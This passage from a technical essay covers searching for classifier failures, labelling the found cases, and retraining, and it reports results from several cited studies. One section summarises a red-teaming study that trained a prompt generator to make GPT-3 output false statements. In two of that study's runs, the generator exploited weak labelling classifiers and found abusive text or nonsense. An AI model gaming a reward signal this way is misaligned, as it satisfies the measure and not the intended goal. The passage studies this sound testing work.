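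A second labeller helps a great deal if the two make their mistakes independently. If a failure counts only when both labellers contradict f, about 47 real failures and 0.9 false ones remain, so 98% of the list is real. This adds little work, because the second labeller only has to label the 77 images on which the first contradicted f.

But labellers tend to make mistakes on the same images. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 images are hard to read, and each labeller gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each labeller's error rate is still 3%, but both are now wrong on a quarter of the hard images. This leaves about 14 false failures alongside 48 real ones, so only 77% of the listed failures are real.

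A majority vote among three people helps even less here. If their errors were independent, 95% of the cases on the list would be real. But on images that each voter gets wrong half the time, the majority is also wrong half the time, so the figure stays at 63%. Requiring everyone to agree works better on such images because it discards many of them.

### How often the intended label is right

The intended label takes no extra work to obtain and is available at every training step. It is wrong whenever the generator has changed the class, and *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* measured how often this happens for five test generators. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from a "5". Four of the five also produced 20 images each for ImageNet, starting from pizzas. Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each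 image, and 220 workers took part in total. For the digit images, they could choose any digit or "Not a handwritten digit/house number". Each survey included one obvious image to catch careless workers.

Riccio and Tonella left out images that only one of the two workers considered valid. The "valid" columns below give the share of the remaining images that people could assign to a class, and the "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that still showed a 5. The last column multiplies these shares by the share of images on which the workers agreed, to give the number of confirmed errors among all 100 house numbers.

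| Generator | What it changes | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept | SVHN, confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches and brightness | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| Sinvad | Internal code of a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | Internal features of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 28 |
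| DeepJanus | Vector drawing of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | 4 |

Sinvad's house numbers are the clearest warning against trusting the intended label. Most of them looked like real house numbers, but few of those still showed the intended 5. In many cases the classifier was probably right, and training it on the intended label would have taught it the wrong answer.

An automatic filter would not have caught this. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that reconstruct each image with a network trained on the classifier's own training data and reject the image if the reconstruction is poor. The filters agreed with people about validity 78% of the time on average. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, because a clean picture of a "1" is typical of the data even if the generator was supposed to draw a "5". They also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which are black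 and white, although human assessors could read most of the images whose validity they agreed on. *DiffGAN* (2024), a method that searches for images on which two classifiers behave differently, also relied on people, in this case three evaluators, to check validity, and some invalid images still got through.

Valid images kept their intended label much more often on ImageNet, at least 83% of the time. But this result covers only one class, and the two workers agreed on the validity of only half of Sinvad's 20 images.

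Maryam and Biagiola repeated the exercise with newer generators, running the GIFTbench search on all three kinds of generator. Two people again judged each image. The table gives the share of all apparent failures that people considered valid and assigned to the intended class, for the larger of two starting noise levels.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, teddy bear | ImageNet, pizza |
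|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 36% | 12% | 10% | 64% | 60% |
| GAN | 44% | 18% | 7% | 27% | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion | 14% | 4% | 43% | 53% | 86% |

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, was the most reliable on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but the least reliable on both sets of digits. Maryam and Biagiola suggest that it did poorly on MNIST because it was originally trained on colour images. The autoencoder's ImageNet figures are based on only 14 and 25 images, because it rarely generated an image that the classifier recognised to begin with.

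A good image model therefore doesn't guarantee that the intended label is correct. A developer also can't assume that a rate measured on one class holds for another, since the same model and search gave 53% for teddy bears and 86% for pizzas. Having people label perhaps 100 apparent failures per class would be enough to reveal a rate as bad as those for SVHN.

### One annotator or several

A single annotator is the cheapest human labeller, and is often good enough for inputs that people find easy. But with only one answer per image, a labelling mistake looks the same as a real classifier error. A second answer reveals some of these mistakes and also shows which images are hard. Song and colleagues' five workers, for instance, all agreed on only about half of the generated images.

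The form should also include an "invalid" option so that people can decline to choose a class. Without it, a worker shown one of DeepJanus's unreadable house numbers would have to guess a digit. A random guess would differ from f's answer nine times in ten, and the search would record each mismatch as a failure.

Angluin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to let a labeller refuse rather than guess. They compare a labeller who may answer "I don't know" on some inputs with one who may give wrong answers on some. In both cases, an adversary chooses those inputs. The learner can also submit whole hypotheses and receive correct counterexamples. If a learner can efficiently learn a class of concepts despite wrong answers, it can also do so despite refusals. Whether the reverse holds was an open question, but they construct a class for which the number of questions needed with wrong answers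 grows faster than any polynomial in the number needed with refusals. Real annotators aren't adversaries, but a search that rewards disagreement seeks out the inputs they label wrongly.

### A stronger model

A stronger model can label every candidate. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Active Image Synthesis for Efficient Labeling*, compared such a model's labels with intended labels, meaning the class requested from the generator. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, a classifier trained on 400 real pictures scored 72.8%. Adding GAN pictures with their intended labels gave 72.3%, while adding 400 randomly generated pictures labelled by a model with 96.7% accuracy gave 76.4%. On MNIST, the intended labels lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.9%, while the stronger model's labels raised it to 90.2%.

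The two sets of pictures came from different generators, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues did notice wrong labels, such as a generated "trouser" that looked more like a dress. The stronger model had also trained on all 60,000 real pictures, an advantage that a developer with 400 would lack. Training on the stronger model's labels gave the smaller classifier some of that advantage.

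Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on the inputs that a search returns. The stronger model has the same two weaknesses as the second reward model in Adv-RM: the search misses any errors that the stronger model shares with f, and it records the stronger model's other errors as errors by f.

### A simulation

For some tasks, a physical calculation can provide the label. It gives consistent answers and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the image, so it suits inputs that no expert has seen. However, the calculation can be slow, and its label is only as accurate as the physics it uses.

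The best-known example is also from Chen and colleagues, who worked with CT scans of patients with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. They wanted to predict leakage around a replacement valve. But simulating blood flow through one complex geometry can take hours, and testing a 3D-printed valve takes an experimenter several days per virtual patient. They therefore chose an easier task, classifying the amount of calcium near the valve as high or low.

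They had 168 patients, with 126 available for training at a time, and trained a GAN to generate virtual scans. They then selected 1,134 scans spread over the generator's 20-dimensional feature space, with more where the classifier was uncertain. This method searches by uncertainty rather than disagreement, but the labelling problem is the same.

The labels in the CT experiment came from a statistical model of pixel brightness, which separated calcium from normal tissue so that calcium volume could be calculated. A radiologist then checked the results by hand and corrected them where necessary. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* credits the study with labels from physics-based simulation and with annotation up to ten times more efficient than random generation, but neither claim quite matches this experiment. For most developers, cheap automatic labels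 checked by an expert may be a more useful precedent than a simulator.

The efficiency figure comes from these averages over four test groups:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 126 real scans | 59.5% |
| Plus 1,134 random virtual scans | 67.3% |
| Plus 1,134 selected virtual scans | 75.6% |
| Plus 10,000 random virtual scans | 78.6% |

The 10,000 random scans gave a better classifier than the 1,134 selected ones. If accuracy rises steadily with the number of random scans, fewer than 10,000 would have matched the selected ones, so selection reduced the number of scans needed by less than a factor of nine. The comparison with an equal number of random scans is more convincing. The selected scans did better by 8.3 percentage points, though that is only about 14 of the 168 patients.

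### Labels collected for the task

Text has no physics to simulate, so developers often use an existing classifier as the labeller. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* while searching for prompts that make GPT-3 write false statements. They collected 20,000 statements from GPT-3 and had two people label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They then trained five classifiers on these labels and used reinforcement learning to train a prompt generator, rewarding it when the classifiers labelled GPT-3's output false. The reward also favoured varied prompts.

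The same search was run with two other sets of classifiers as labellers. One set was trained on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. The other was trained on the 20,000 GPT-3 statements, with labels from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo instead of people. The percentages are the share of text that each set labelled false before and after the search.

| Source of labels | Before | After | Text the search found |
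|---|---|---|---|
| People, for this task | 30% | 74% | Claims about US politics, on topics common in misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 17% | 76% | Abusive text or nonsense resembling code |

Judged by the classifiers' outputs, all three searches succeeded, and the one with the ready-made labels had the highest success rate. Only reading the generated text revealed that two of the searches had found mistakes by the labeller. The CREAK classifiers were trained only on claims and could only output true or false, so they had to give abusive text one of those labels, and the prompt generator learned to exploit this.

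The evidence for the task-specific labels is weaker than the table suggests. No one collected new human labels for the output of the three searches, so the last column rests on the researchers' own reading. Many of the political examples that Casper and colleagues print are unfinished or garbled sentences, which annotators following their instructions would label "neither". On validation data, their classifiers recognised only 19% of "neither" statements and 44% of false ones. Such classifiers are a poor source of final labels for retraining. They may still be adequate for steering a search, as Casper and colleagues argue that accuracy matters less than whether the classifier gives a useful reward.

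An overall agreement rate can mislead when the search is for false statements. ChatGPT matched the combined human label on 54% of the statements, nearly as often as the two human labels matched each other (60.5%). But people labelled 22% of the 20,000 statements false, and ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter of those false. It labelled 14% of all the statements false, and people agreed with it on fewer than half of them.

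Current models would probably do better on common knowledge than ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, which is old. But they may still be vulnerable to text that a generator has optimised, as Llama 405B seems to have been in the Adv-RM experiments. A developer who uses a language model as the labeller should therefore measure its precision on the cases the search finds, and measure it separately for the label that counts as a failure.

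### Inputs without a clear label

Even careful annotators will disagree on some inputs. Developers can discard these inputs, record the disagreement as a soft label, or rewrite the labelling instructions. The right choice depends on why the annotators disagree.

Asking the same annotators again helps show whether an image is unclear or they are applying different rules. Angluin and colleagues distinguish persistent errors, where a labeller gives the same wrong answer every time, from errors that vary between attempts. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer can correct errors that vary, but not persistent ones. An image is probably unclear if the same annotator calls it a 5 one day and a 7 another. If one annotator always says 5 and another always says 7, they may be applying different rules, and better instructions could resolve the disagreement.

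Casper and colleagues added a "neither" label after reading GPT-3's statements and finding many that were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. They asked annotators to judge what a typical adult would find accurate, so the annotators labelled as true the claim that camels store water in their humps. Someone building a classifier of scientific fact would need a different rule. Developers who change their labelling scheme have to relabel the earlier cases, or the training data will mix two standards.

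Unclear images can be discarded if the classifier will never receive them in use, such as a blur between two digits. Angluin and colleagues formalise this by counting a hypothesis as correct if it differs from the target only on inputs that the labeller declined to label. But unclear inputs may also occur in the natural distribution. The two workers in Riccio and Tonella's study disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of each generator's house numbers, and real photographs of house numbers are often blurred too. A classifier trained only on clear photographs has no examples of how to label the unclear ones.

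For those inputs, a soft label keeps the split between annotators. If three of five people choose "5" and two choose "7", and s is the probability f gives to "5", the training loss is

−0.6 log s − 0.4 log(1 − s).

This is lowest at s = 0.6, so f learns to give probabilities that reflect the annotators' disagreement, whereas a majority label would push s towards 1. The split is a rough estimate, because with five annotators its standard error is about 22 percentage points. These sampling errors average out over many similar images, but a single image with a 3–2 split shouldn't count as an error by f, whichever digit f predicts. Soft labels are a bad idea when the disagreement comes from careless labelling, because f would learn to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

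Developers who want to estimate an error rate should apply any discard rule without looking at f's answers. Suppose a test contains 60 unreadable images with arbitrary labels, and f happens to match 30 of the labels. If developers review only the apparent failures, they will discard the 30 images counted as errors but keep the 30 counted as correct, which makes f look better than it is. Sending only the apparent failures to a second labeller is still a sensible way to save work when collecting training cases.

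## Putting the labelled cases back into training

Training on correctly labelled cases can still make a classifier f worse. The cases found by a search are harder than natural inputs and often resemble one another, so f may get better at them but worse at the inputs it will receive in use. How much this happens depends on how developers mix the cases into the training data and when they stop training.

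### One round at a time

Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, kept the search, the labelling and the retraining as separate steps. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images and then left it unchanged. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which turns an image x into a list of features φ(x) and picks a class by the sign of Wφ(x) + b, where training sets W and b. An image that scores zero lies exactly on f's boundary. The search looked for random numbers z that solve

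min over z of |Wφ(G(z)) + b|.

This is a search for uncertainty rather than disagreement. The formula contains no intended label, so the search gains nothing by changing an image's class, but it may well lead to images that people find ambiguous too. The rounds went like this:

1. Label 50 randomly chosen real images and train f on them.
2. Use gradient descent on z to find ten generated images close to f's boundary, restarting it now and then to find different ones.
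3. Have people label the ten images.
4. Add them to the training data, retrain f, and return to step 2 until the labelling budget runs out.

Zhu and Bento trained f to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST and tested it on USPS, a different set of handwritten digits. An SVM trained on all of the roughly 11,000 MNIST images of the two digits scored 70.44% on USPS, and training with the search beat that score with about 350 labels. In a separate comparison with 250 labels each, training with the search scored 76.42% and ordinary training scored 67.87%.

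Guessing would score about 50% on this task, so all these classifiers were poor. Zhu and Bento chose a simple SVM because they wanted to compare ways of picking training images. The gain may not carry over to a network that already classifies USPS digits well.

The method did worse in other experiments. When the test digits also came from MNIST, accuracy began to fall after about 100 samples. On CIFAR-10, the labellers could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses and let the labellers skip images they could not identify.

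### Starting again or carrying on

Retraining an SVM on a few hundred images is cheap, but retraining a large network can be the main cost of a round. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, avoided this cost by carrying on from the current weights. Their method, deliberate practice, uses no real training images. A text-to-image diffusion model draws images from class names, which also serve as the labels:

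1. Generate a starting set and train f on it.
2. Check f's accuracy on real validation images at regular intervals.
3. If accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, generate new images that f finds hard and add them to the set.
4. Continue training f on old and new images together, and return to step 2.
5. Towards the end, stop adding images and lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights.

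One run on ImageNet added images ten times within 100,000 training steps. Retraining from scratch for 100,000 steps after each addition would have taken more than a million steps. The learning rate stayed constant for most of the run so that f could still adapt to the new images.

Neither group compared the two choices on the same data. A classifier that continues training may lose accuracy on older cases after each addition. Retraining from scratch on the full data avoids this, but the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different classifiers, and a change between rounds may be due to chance.

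In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) measured this randomness in networks that outline camouflaged animals. They added 1,000 generated images to 4,447 labelled ones and retrained from scratch. With three runs per method, choosing images by the network's uncertainty seemed to beat random choice by 0.0050 on a quality score from 0 to 1. With eight runs, the gap shrank to 0.0024, below the 0.0069 they required to call a difference real. A developer who trains only once per round could not detect a gain of that size.

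### Training both networks at once

Developers can also do without rounds and update f and the generator alternately, batch by batch. Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, did this for traffic signs, starting from a GAN that could already draw a requested sign. At each step they updated the discriminator, the generator and then f. The generator's loss was

log(1 − D(x, y)) − λL(x, y),

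where x is the generated image, y is the intended label, D(x, y) is the discriminator's output and L(x, y) is f's loss. The minus sign before λ means that the generator learns to raise f's loss. The program computes the gradient that would lower L, then reverses its sign before passing it from f back to the generator.

Vandenhende and colleagues limited the weight of the difficulty term with a constant of 0.1, to give realism priority, and let λ grow as f improved. As printed, their formula for λ gives negative values, which would reward easy images. They presumably meant

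λ = 0.1 · (2/(1 + e^(−10t)) − 1),

where t is the fraction of training completed. This rises from 0 to about 0.046 after a tenth of the training and 0.085 after a quarter.

With real images alone, f scored 83.38% on the test signs. Adding images from the ordinary GAN gave 83.23%, and using the three-player method gave 85.41%. The extra images helped only when the generator made them harder. Without any real images, the ordinary GAN gave 77.08% and the three-player method 79.83%. The evidence is limited because there is only one figure per method, with no spread across runs. The changing generator also supplied more varied images than the fixed one, which may explain part of the gain.

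Nobody checked the labels. In a toy experiment with two overlapping clusters of points, the generator learned to place its points in the overlap, where the intended label is little better than chance. For traffic signs, the discriminator provides some protection against wrong labels because it receives the intended label with the image and can learn to reject a sign of the wrong class.

### How many cases to add

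Even a small share of generated cases can do harm. Suppose f is too inflexible to separate the earlier pocket of "positive" inputs, from 0.10 to 0.12, and must give one label to everything from 0.05 to 0.17. Answering "negative" there is wrong on 2% of natural inputs, while answering "positive" is wrong on 10%, so training on natural data alone leads f to answer "negative".

Suppose a share s of the training data comes from a generator that draws only from the pocket. The training error from this stretch is then s + 0.02(1 − s) if f answers "negative" and 0.10(1 − s) if it answers "positive". Above s = 7.4%, "positive" has the lower training error, so f switches to "positive" and its error on natural inputs rises from 2% to 10%, even though every label is correct.

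A more flexible classifier could fit the pocket exactly, but only if the training data show where the pocket ends. Labelled cases from just outside it would help more than more cases from inside it. To check whether retraining has made the classifier worse on natural inputs, developers can vary the share of generated cases in the training data and compare the error on natural validation data. The error on generated cases is not a useful check because it falls whether or not the classifier gets worse on natural inputs.

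Generated cases work better as an addition to real data than as a replacement for it. On ImageNet, a classifier that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained on 9.1 million generated images scored 55.1%, while one trained on 1.3 million real images scored 82.6%. In *Disentanglement based Active Learning*, Kappiyath, Silpa and Sumitra (2019) had people label as many generated images as there were real ones, but f still scored lower when trained on the generated images than when trained on the real ones.

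Adding images can also reduce how often f trains on the original ones. Dobhal and Singh noticed that their program fixed the number of training steps per pass, so each added image displaced an original one. They raised the number from 253 to 341 for one of their two networks, and made a similar increase for the other, but targeting still did no better than random choice. Other experiments may be more sensitive to this, so a fair comparison should train f on the original data equally often with and without the generated cases.

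### Forgetting and replay

When the generator moves on to new errors, f trains on the new images, and the weight changes that fit them can undo what f learned from older ones. Patel, Mopuri and Qiu (2023) studied this problem in data-free distillation in *Learning to Retain while Acquiring*. They compared replay from a memory bank, which stores some earlier images, with generative replay, which trains an extra network to imitate earlier images and samples from it later.

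Simply adding the losses on old and new images can pull the student's weights θ in conflicting directions. Patel and colleagues therefore take a trial step on the new images, θ′ = θ − α∇L_new(θ), and minimise L_new(θ) + L_old(θ′). For a small step size α,

L_old(θ′) ≈ L_old(θ) − α ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ).

The dot product is positive when a step that helps with the new images also helps with the old ones, so training favours weights where the two gradients point in similar directions. The table gives the student's average test accuracy, in per cent, over the last fifth of training.

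| Replay | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72 | 92.32 | 75.94 | 44.38 |
| Memory bank, losses added | 81.67 | 92.31 | 75.48 | 46.17 |
| Memory bank, trial step | 95.59 | 93.09 | 76.50 | 46.52 |
| Generative replay, losses added | 95.85 | 92.92 | 76.46 | 48.33 |
| Generative replay, trial step | 95.91 | 93.48 | 76.75 | 48.48 |

Replay made a clear difference only on Tiny-ImageNet. A plain memory bank was harmful on SVHN, where the student's accuracy fell as training went on. Replay helped more early in training. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 run, accuracy was 83.57% without replay and 88.07% with generative replay and the trial step.

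These students had no real images to train on, whereas a classifier that keeps its original data in every batch has less to forget. For developers who retrain in rounds, replay may only require keeping the earlier cases. Vandenhende and colleagues mixed real images, images from the initial generator and images from the current one in each batch to keep f from forgetting signs that were hard early on. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues kept all the images and tried drawing the new ones twice as often as the old ones, which made almost no difference (68.01% against 68.04%).

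Keeping old cases also keeps their wrong labels. Kappiyath and colleagues accept the intended label automatically when f agrees with it and ask a person otherwise. In every later round, they run the new f on the automatically labelled images and send any disagreements to a person. This recheck matters most for classes that the generator often renders incorrectly. On Fashion-MNIST, only 18.5% of the images meant to be shirts were shirts. But by then f has trained on the labels it is checking, so the check will miss any wrong label that f has memorised. Rechecking with a classifier that did not train on those images would be safer.

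### Near-duplicates and random samples

Zhu and Bento suggest that accuracy on MNIST may fall because f's boundary barely moves between rounds, so each new search ends near the same points and the training set fills up with near-copies. If their count of 100 samples includes the 50 starting images, generated images made up half of the training set when accuracy began to fall. A method that selects from a fixed collection of real images avoids this repetition because it runs out of images near one part of the boundary and has to look elsewhere.

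They did not test this explanation, but a developer could test it by measuring the distance from each new case to its nearest earlier case. If that distance shrinks from round to round while natural accuracy falls, near-copies are a likely cause. Adv-RM's reward models had a similar problem when developers added more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs.

To remedy this, Zhu and Bento ran one round of random sampling after every five rounds of search. On USPS, this mixed scheme did better than either search or random sampling alone. They did not report its results on MNIST's own test digits, where accuracy had fallen. Random samples can also fall in small regions that an uncertainty search misses.

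Near-copies are not always harmful. In *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2019) selected 100 real images in each round for which f's predictions were uncertain, and obtained human labels for them. They then used an autoencoder to make a slightly altered copy of each image, which they gave the same label. Because the copies came from 100 different images, they were not concentrated at one point of the boundary.

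The following CIFAR-10 accuracies, for a ResNet-18 network, separate the parts of the method:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly selected real images | 77.3% |
| Real images selected for uncertainty | 79.7% |
| Unselected real images plus generated ones | 85.1% |
| Selected real images plus ordinary generated ones | 86.8% |
| Selected real images plus near-copies | 87.6% |

Most of the gain came from adding generated images at all. Selecting the real images by uncertainty added about two points, and using near-copies of them added less than one. On MNIST, selection did worse than random choice for roughly the first 75 rounds, which is another reason to include random samples, especially in the early rounds.

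Tran and colleagues criticise Zhu and Bento for training the generator only once, so that it cannot change as f does. The search over z adapts in every round, but it can find only inputs that the original GAN can generate. Training the generator further removes that limit, but the generator may then drift into producing inputs of the wrong class.

### Whether hard cases are worth the trouble

The best case for seeking out hard images comes from deliberate practice. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues measure difficulty by the entropy of f's output,

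H = −Σ f(y | x) log f(y | x),

which is highest when f spreads its probability evenly over the classes. As the diffusion model draws an image, they add ω times the gradient of H to each step. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, f scored 61.6% with ω = 0, 66.7% with 0.03, 68.0% with 0.05 and 66.9% with 0.07. Too much difficulty lowers accuracy, and they suspect harmful outliers. On the full ImageNet, 640,000 images produced this way gave 47.9%, while 13 million ordinary generated images gave only 45.6%.

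Dobhal and Singh found no such benefit. They grouped unlabelled real images into 75 clusters, measured the network's uncertainty on each, and chose more generated images resembling the uncertain clusters. This did no better than choosing at random. They then replaced the uncertainty scores with each cluster's true error on the test set, which no developer would know, and the difference from random choice was still only 0.0008.

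They also ran a control that most studies lack. A targeted set differs from a random one in which clusters it favours and in how unevenly it is spread across them. To separate these effects, they kept the uneven spread but reversed the ranking, giving the most images to the clusters where the network was most certain. In a later analysis of how accurately one of their two networks traced outlines, targeted images worked better than random ones, but the reversed selection helped about as much. The gain evidently came from concentrating on a few clusters rather than from picking difficult ones.

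Their generator was also limited to painting new backgrounds around existing animals, and the search could only choose among images the generator had already made. Only about a fifth of the variation in error lay between clusters, so choosing clusters well could not have corrected most of it. Deliberate practice instead adjusts every image to make it harder for f, which is closer to a generator search. But neither it nor the three-player GAN was compared with a control that had the same concentration but a meaningless difficulty signal, so part of their gains may also have come from concentration.

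### Correcting for a chosen sample

Generated cases change the proportions of the training data, so f minimises its average loss over the wrong distribution. The weights p(x)/q(x), which Uesato and colleagues used to estimate error rates, can also correct the training loss. If q is now the distribution of the whole training set, then

E_p[loss(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · loss(x)],

provided q covers everything that p does. Multiplying each case's loss by p(x)/q(x) restores the natural proportions.

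Suppose half of the training set consists of cases added from the pocket and the other half of natural examples. Because 2% of the natural examples also fall in the pocket, it makes up 51% of the training set. Each pocket case therefore gets a weight of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.04, and every other case gets a weight of 2. With these weights, the inflexible classifier again labels the whole stretch "negative", and its error returns to 2%. The weights undo the harm, but they also remove the emphasis on the pocket that the developers wanted. They make less difference for a classifier flexible enough to fit every case.

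As with testing, developers can seldom compute these weights, because they have no formula for p and a GAN provides none for its own images. In theory, a discriminator could supply the ratio p/q, since the best discriminator between natural and training images outputs D = p/(p + q), so D/(1 − D) = p/q. In practice, discriminators pick up on irrelevant traces. Dobhal and Singh found that a classifier could separate images from re-saved copies of the same images with a score of 0.9928, where 1 is perfect. A discriminator that relied on such traces would give useful images weights near zero.

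Even correct weights can make the effective number of cases, roughly (Σw)²/Σw², much smaller than the actual number. If one case in a thousand has a weight of 100 and the rest have 0.1, the effective number is about four.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues come closer to having a known weight for each image. They describe their hard images as a sample from dQ = π dP, where log π is proportional to the entropy H. Weighting each image by 1/π would undo the selection, but it would recover P, the diffusion model's ordinary output, rather than the distribution of natural photographs. They use the formula only to make images harder and do not reweight the loss.

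Most developers instead try to keep the generated data close to natural data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that using synthetic images indiscriminately can worsen performance on new data, and lists earlier remedies such as fine-tuning the generator towards the target distribution and basing its images on real ones. *Uncertainty-Aware ControlNet* (2025), a method for image segmentation, also matches difficulty, so that hard images are roughly as common in the generated data as in the target data. It fits a normal distribution to the uncertainty of unlabelled target images, draws the uncertainty of each generated image from that distribution, and makes one generated image per labelled real one.

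Weights based on x alone cannot correct a selection that depends on the label. Suppose f labels 100 ambiguous images "5", and people label 60 of them "5" and 40 "7". If the developers keep only the disagreements, they add 40 images, all labelled "7", and f learns to answer "7" where most people answer "5". Keeping all 100 labelled images avoids the problem and requires no extra labelling.

### When to stop

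Many experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds or labels. Zhu and Bento continued until the labelling budget ran out, even after accuracy on MNIST had begun to fall. Dunn and colleagues ran thirty rounds. Tran and colleagues stopped after 150, when their method matched a classifier trained on the whole labelled MNIST set. A developer who is still paying for labels can't make that comparison, because it requires a fully labelled training set.

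Another option is to stop when the search no longer succeeds, which happened after two rounds in Adv-RM. However, a failed search is weak evidence that f has few errors left.

Deliberate practice adds data when validation performance plateaus, and developers could use the same signal to decide when to stop. When new images were requested after seven checks without improvement, f at first trained on each image about seven times before more arrived. Once the set had grown to 1.3 million images, f trained on each only 0.7 times on average and kept triggering requests for more. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore raised the limit on checks as the set grew. This improved accuracy on the validation images from 67.2% to 68.0% but lowered it on a much larger set of held-out images from 70.4% to 69.3%, so the main advantage of a growing limit may be that it is easier to tune.

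A developer with natural validation data can save the classifier after every round, keep the best one, and stop after several rounds without improvement. The final accuracy estimate should come from a separate natural test set, because picking the best of many rounds favours classifiers that scored well on the validation images by chance. Without any validation data, as in data-free distillation, the developer has to use the classifier from the last round. Patel and colleagues therefore value steady accuracy more than a high peak.

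Stopping at a plateau can also end the search too early if the aim is to correct rare errors. Fixing a mistake that affects one natural input in 10,000 corrects an average of only 0.5 images in a validation set of 5,000, so the developer would see no improvement and might stop while each round was still correcting real errors. For such errors, a better signal is the number of human-confirmed errors per hundred images judged, with the images drawn from a generator newly trained against the current f.

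## Measuring whether the errors shrank or moved

After a few rounds of retraining, the generator usually produces fewer inputs that f gets wrong. This may mean that f agrees with the labeller more often on the inputs it will receive in use, but the number can also fall when f has not improved on those inputs or has got worse.

### Four outcomes

Let D₀ be the disagreement region before retraining and D₁ the region afterwards. The probability of each region under p, the natural distribution, is err(p) at that time. Retraining can have four outcomes:

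1. The region shrinks under p, so p(D₁) is smaller than p(D₀).
2. The region shrinks only under q, the search distribution. f now gets many generated inputs right, but such inputs are so rare in use that err(p) hardly changes.
3. The errors move. D₁ contains many inputs that were outside D₀, because retraining spoiled answers that used to be right.
4. The remaining failures are inputs on which people hesitate too. f still differs from the intended label, but people split their votes or decline to choose a class.

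Errors can move even while err(p) falls, if retraining corrects more of them than it creates. To find out what happened, a developer can run six tests on both the old and the new classifier:

1. A fixed natural test set, which nobody has used for training or for choosing between rounds.
2. Unseen cases from the same generator.
3. A generator retrained against the new f, with the same budget as the search against the old one.
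4. A different kind of generator, such as a diffusion model if the training cases came from a GAN.
5. Near-identical pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of the labeller's boundary.
6. A human audit of the labels in every generated set.

The table shows the results to expect from each outcome.

| Outcome | Natural test set | Same generator | Retrained or different generator | Human audit of remaining failures |
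|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region shrank under p | Fewer errors | Fewer failures | Usually fewer failures | Mostly confirmed |
| Region shrank under q only | Little change | Fewer failures | Often as many failures | Mostly confirmed |
| Errors moved | Many new errors on inputs that f used to get right | Fewer failures | New kinds of failure | Mostly confirmed |
| People hesitate too | Varies | Some failures remain | Some failures remain | Split votes |

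The error rate on natural inputs distinguishes a real improvement from one limited to q. Counting the natural inputs that changed from right to wrong shows whether errors moved, which the overall error rate may not reveal. Only the human audit distinguishes hesitation from the other three outcomes.

Suppose f differs from the intended label on 400 of 1,000 generated images before retraining, and human auditors confirm 320 of these as errors. After retraining, f differs on 100, of which the auditors confirm 20, split on 50 and agree with f on 30. Disagreements have fallen by 75% and confirmed errors by 94%. Retraining again on the intended labels for these 100 images would train f mostly on disputed or wrong labels. The auditors should not know f's answers, and each round needs its own audit.

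The near-identical pairs are a check for overgeneralisation. In the earlier pocket example, the labeller's answer is "positive" for 0.11 and "negative" for 0.09. The old f classified both as negative, and the retrained f classifies both as positive, as it does everything from 0.05 to 0.17. Retraining therefore corrected one answer and broke the other. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, f fails it before and after retraining. For images, someone can make such a pair by editing a confirmed failure until people change their answer. When the labeller is a network, transition curves provide a similar check.

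### Why unseen cases from the same generator mislead

Unseen images from the same generator still come from the distribution that f has just trained on. A low failure rate on them shows that f has learned to handle q. It could have done so by overgeneralising, or by learning a special rule for images with the generator's traces. Such a rule would leave f's answers on real photographs unchanged.

Even an average over several attacks can hide whether the errors shrank or moved. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) describes network intrusion detectors retrained on three classes: normal traffic, ordinary attacks and adversarially altered attacks. The average success rate of the altered attacks fell from 0.56 to 0.25, but the improvement varied by attack type. A detector with a separate class for altered attacks can score well by learning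 the traces of the altered attacks in its training data, which may not help it detect others.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) explains that researchers use the term "unforeseen robustness" for the goal of defending against attacks the defender does not know. The different generator in the fourth test can test for this only while its output stays out of training, so developers who retrain on the inputs it finds need another generator.

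### Counting the new mistakes

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old classifier gets it right and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the error rate is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so the error rate can stay almost the same even when many inputs flip.

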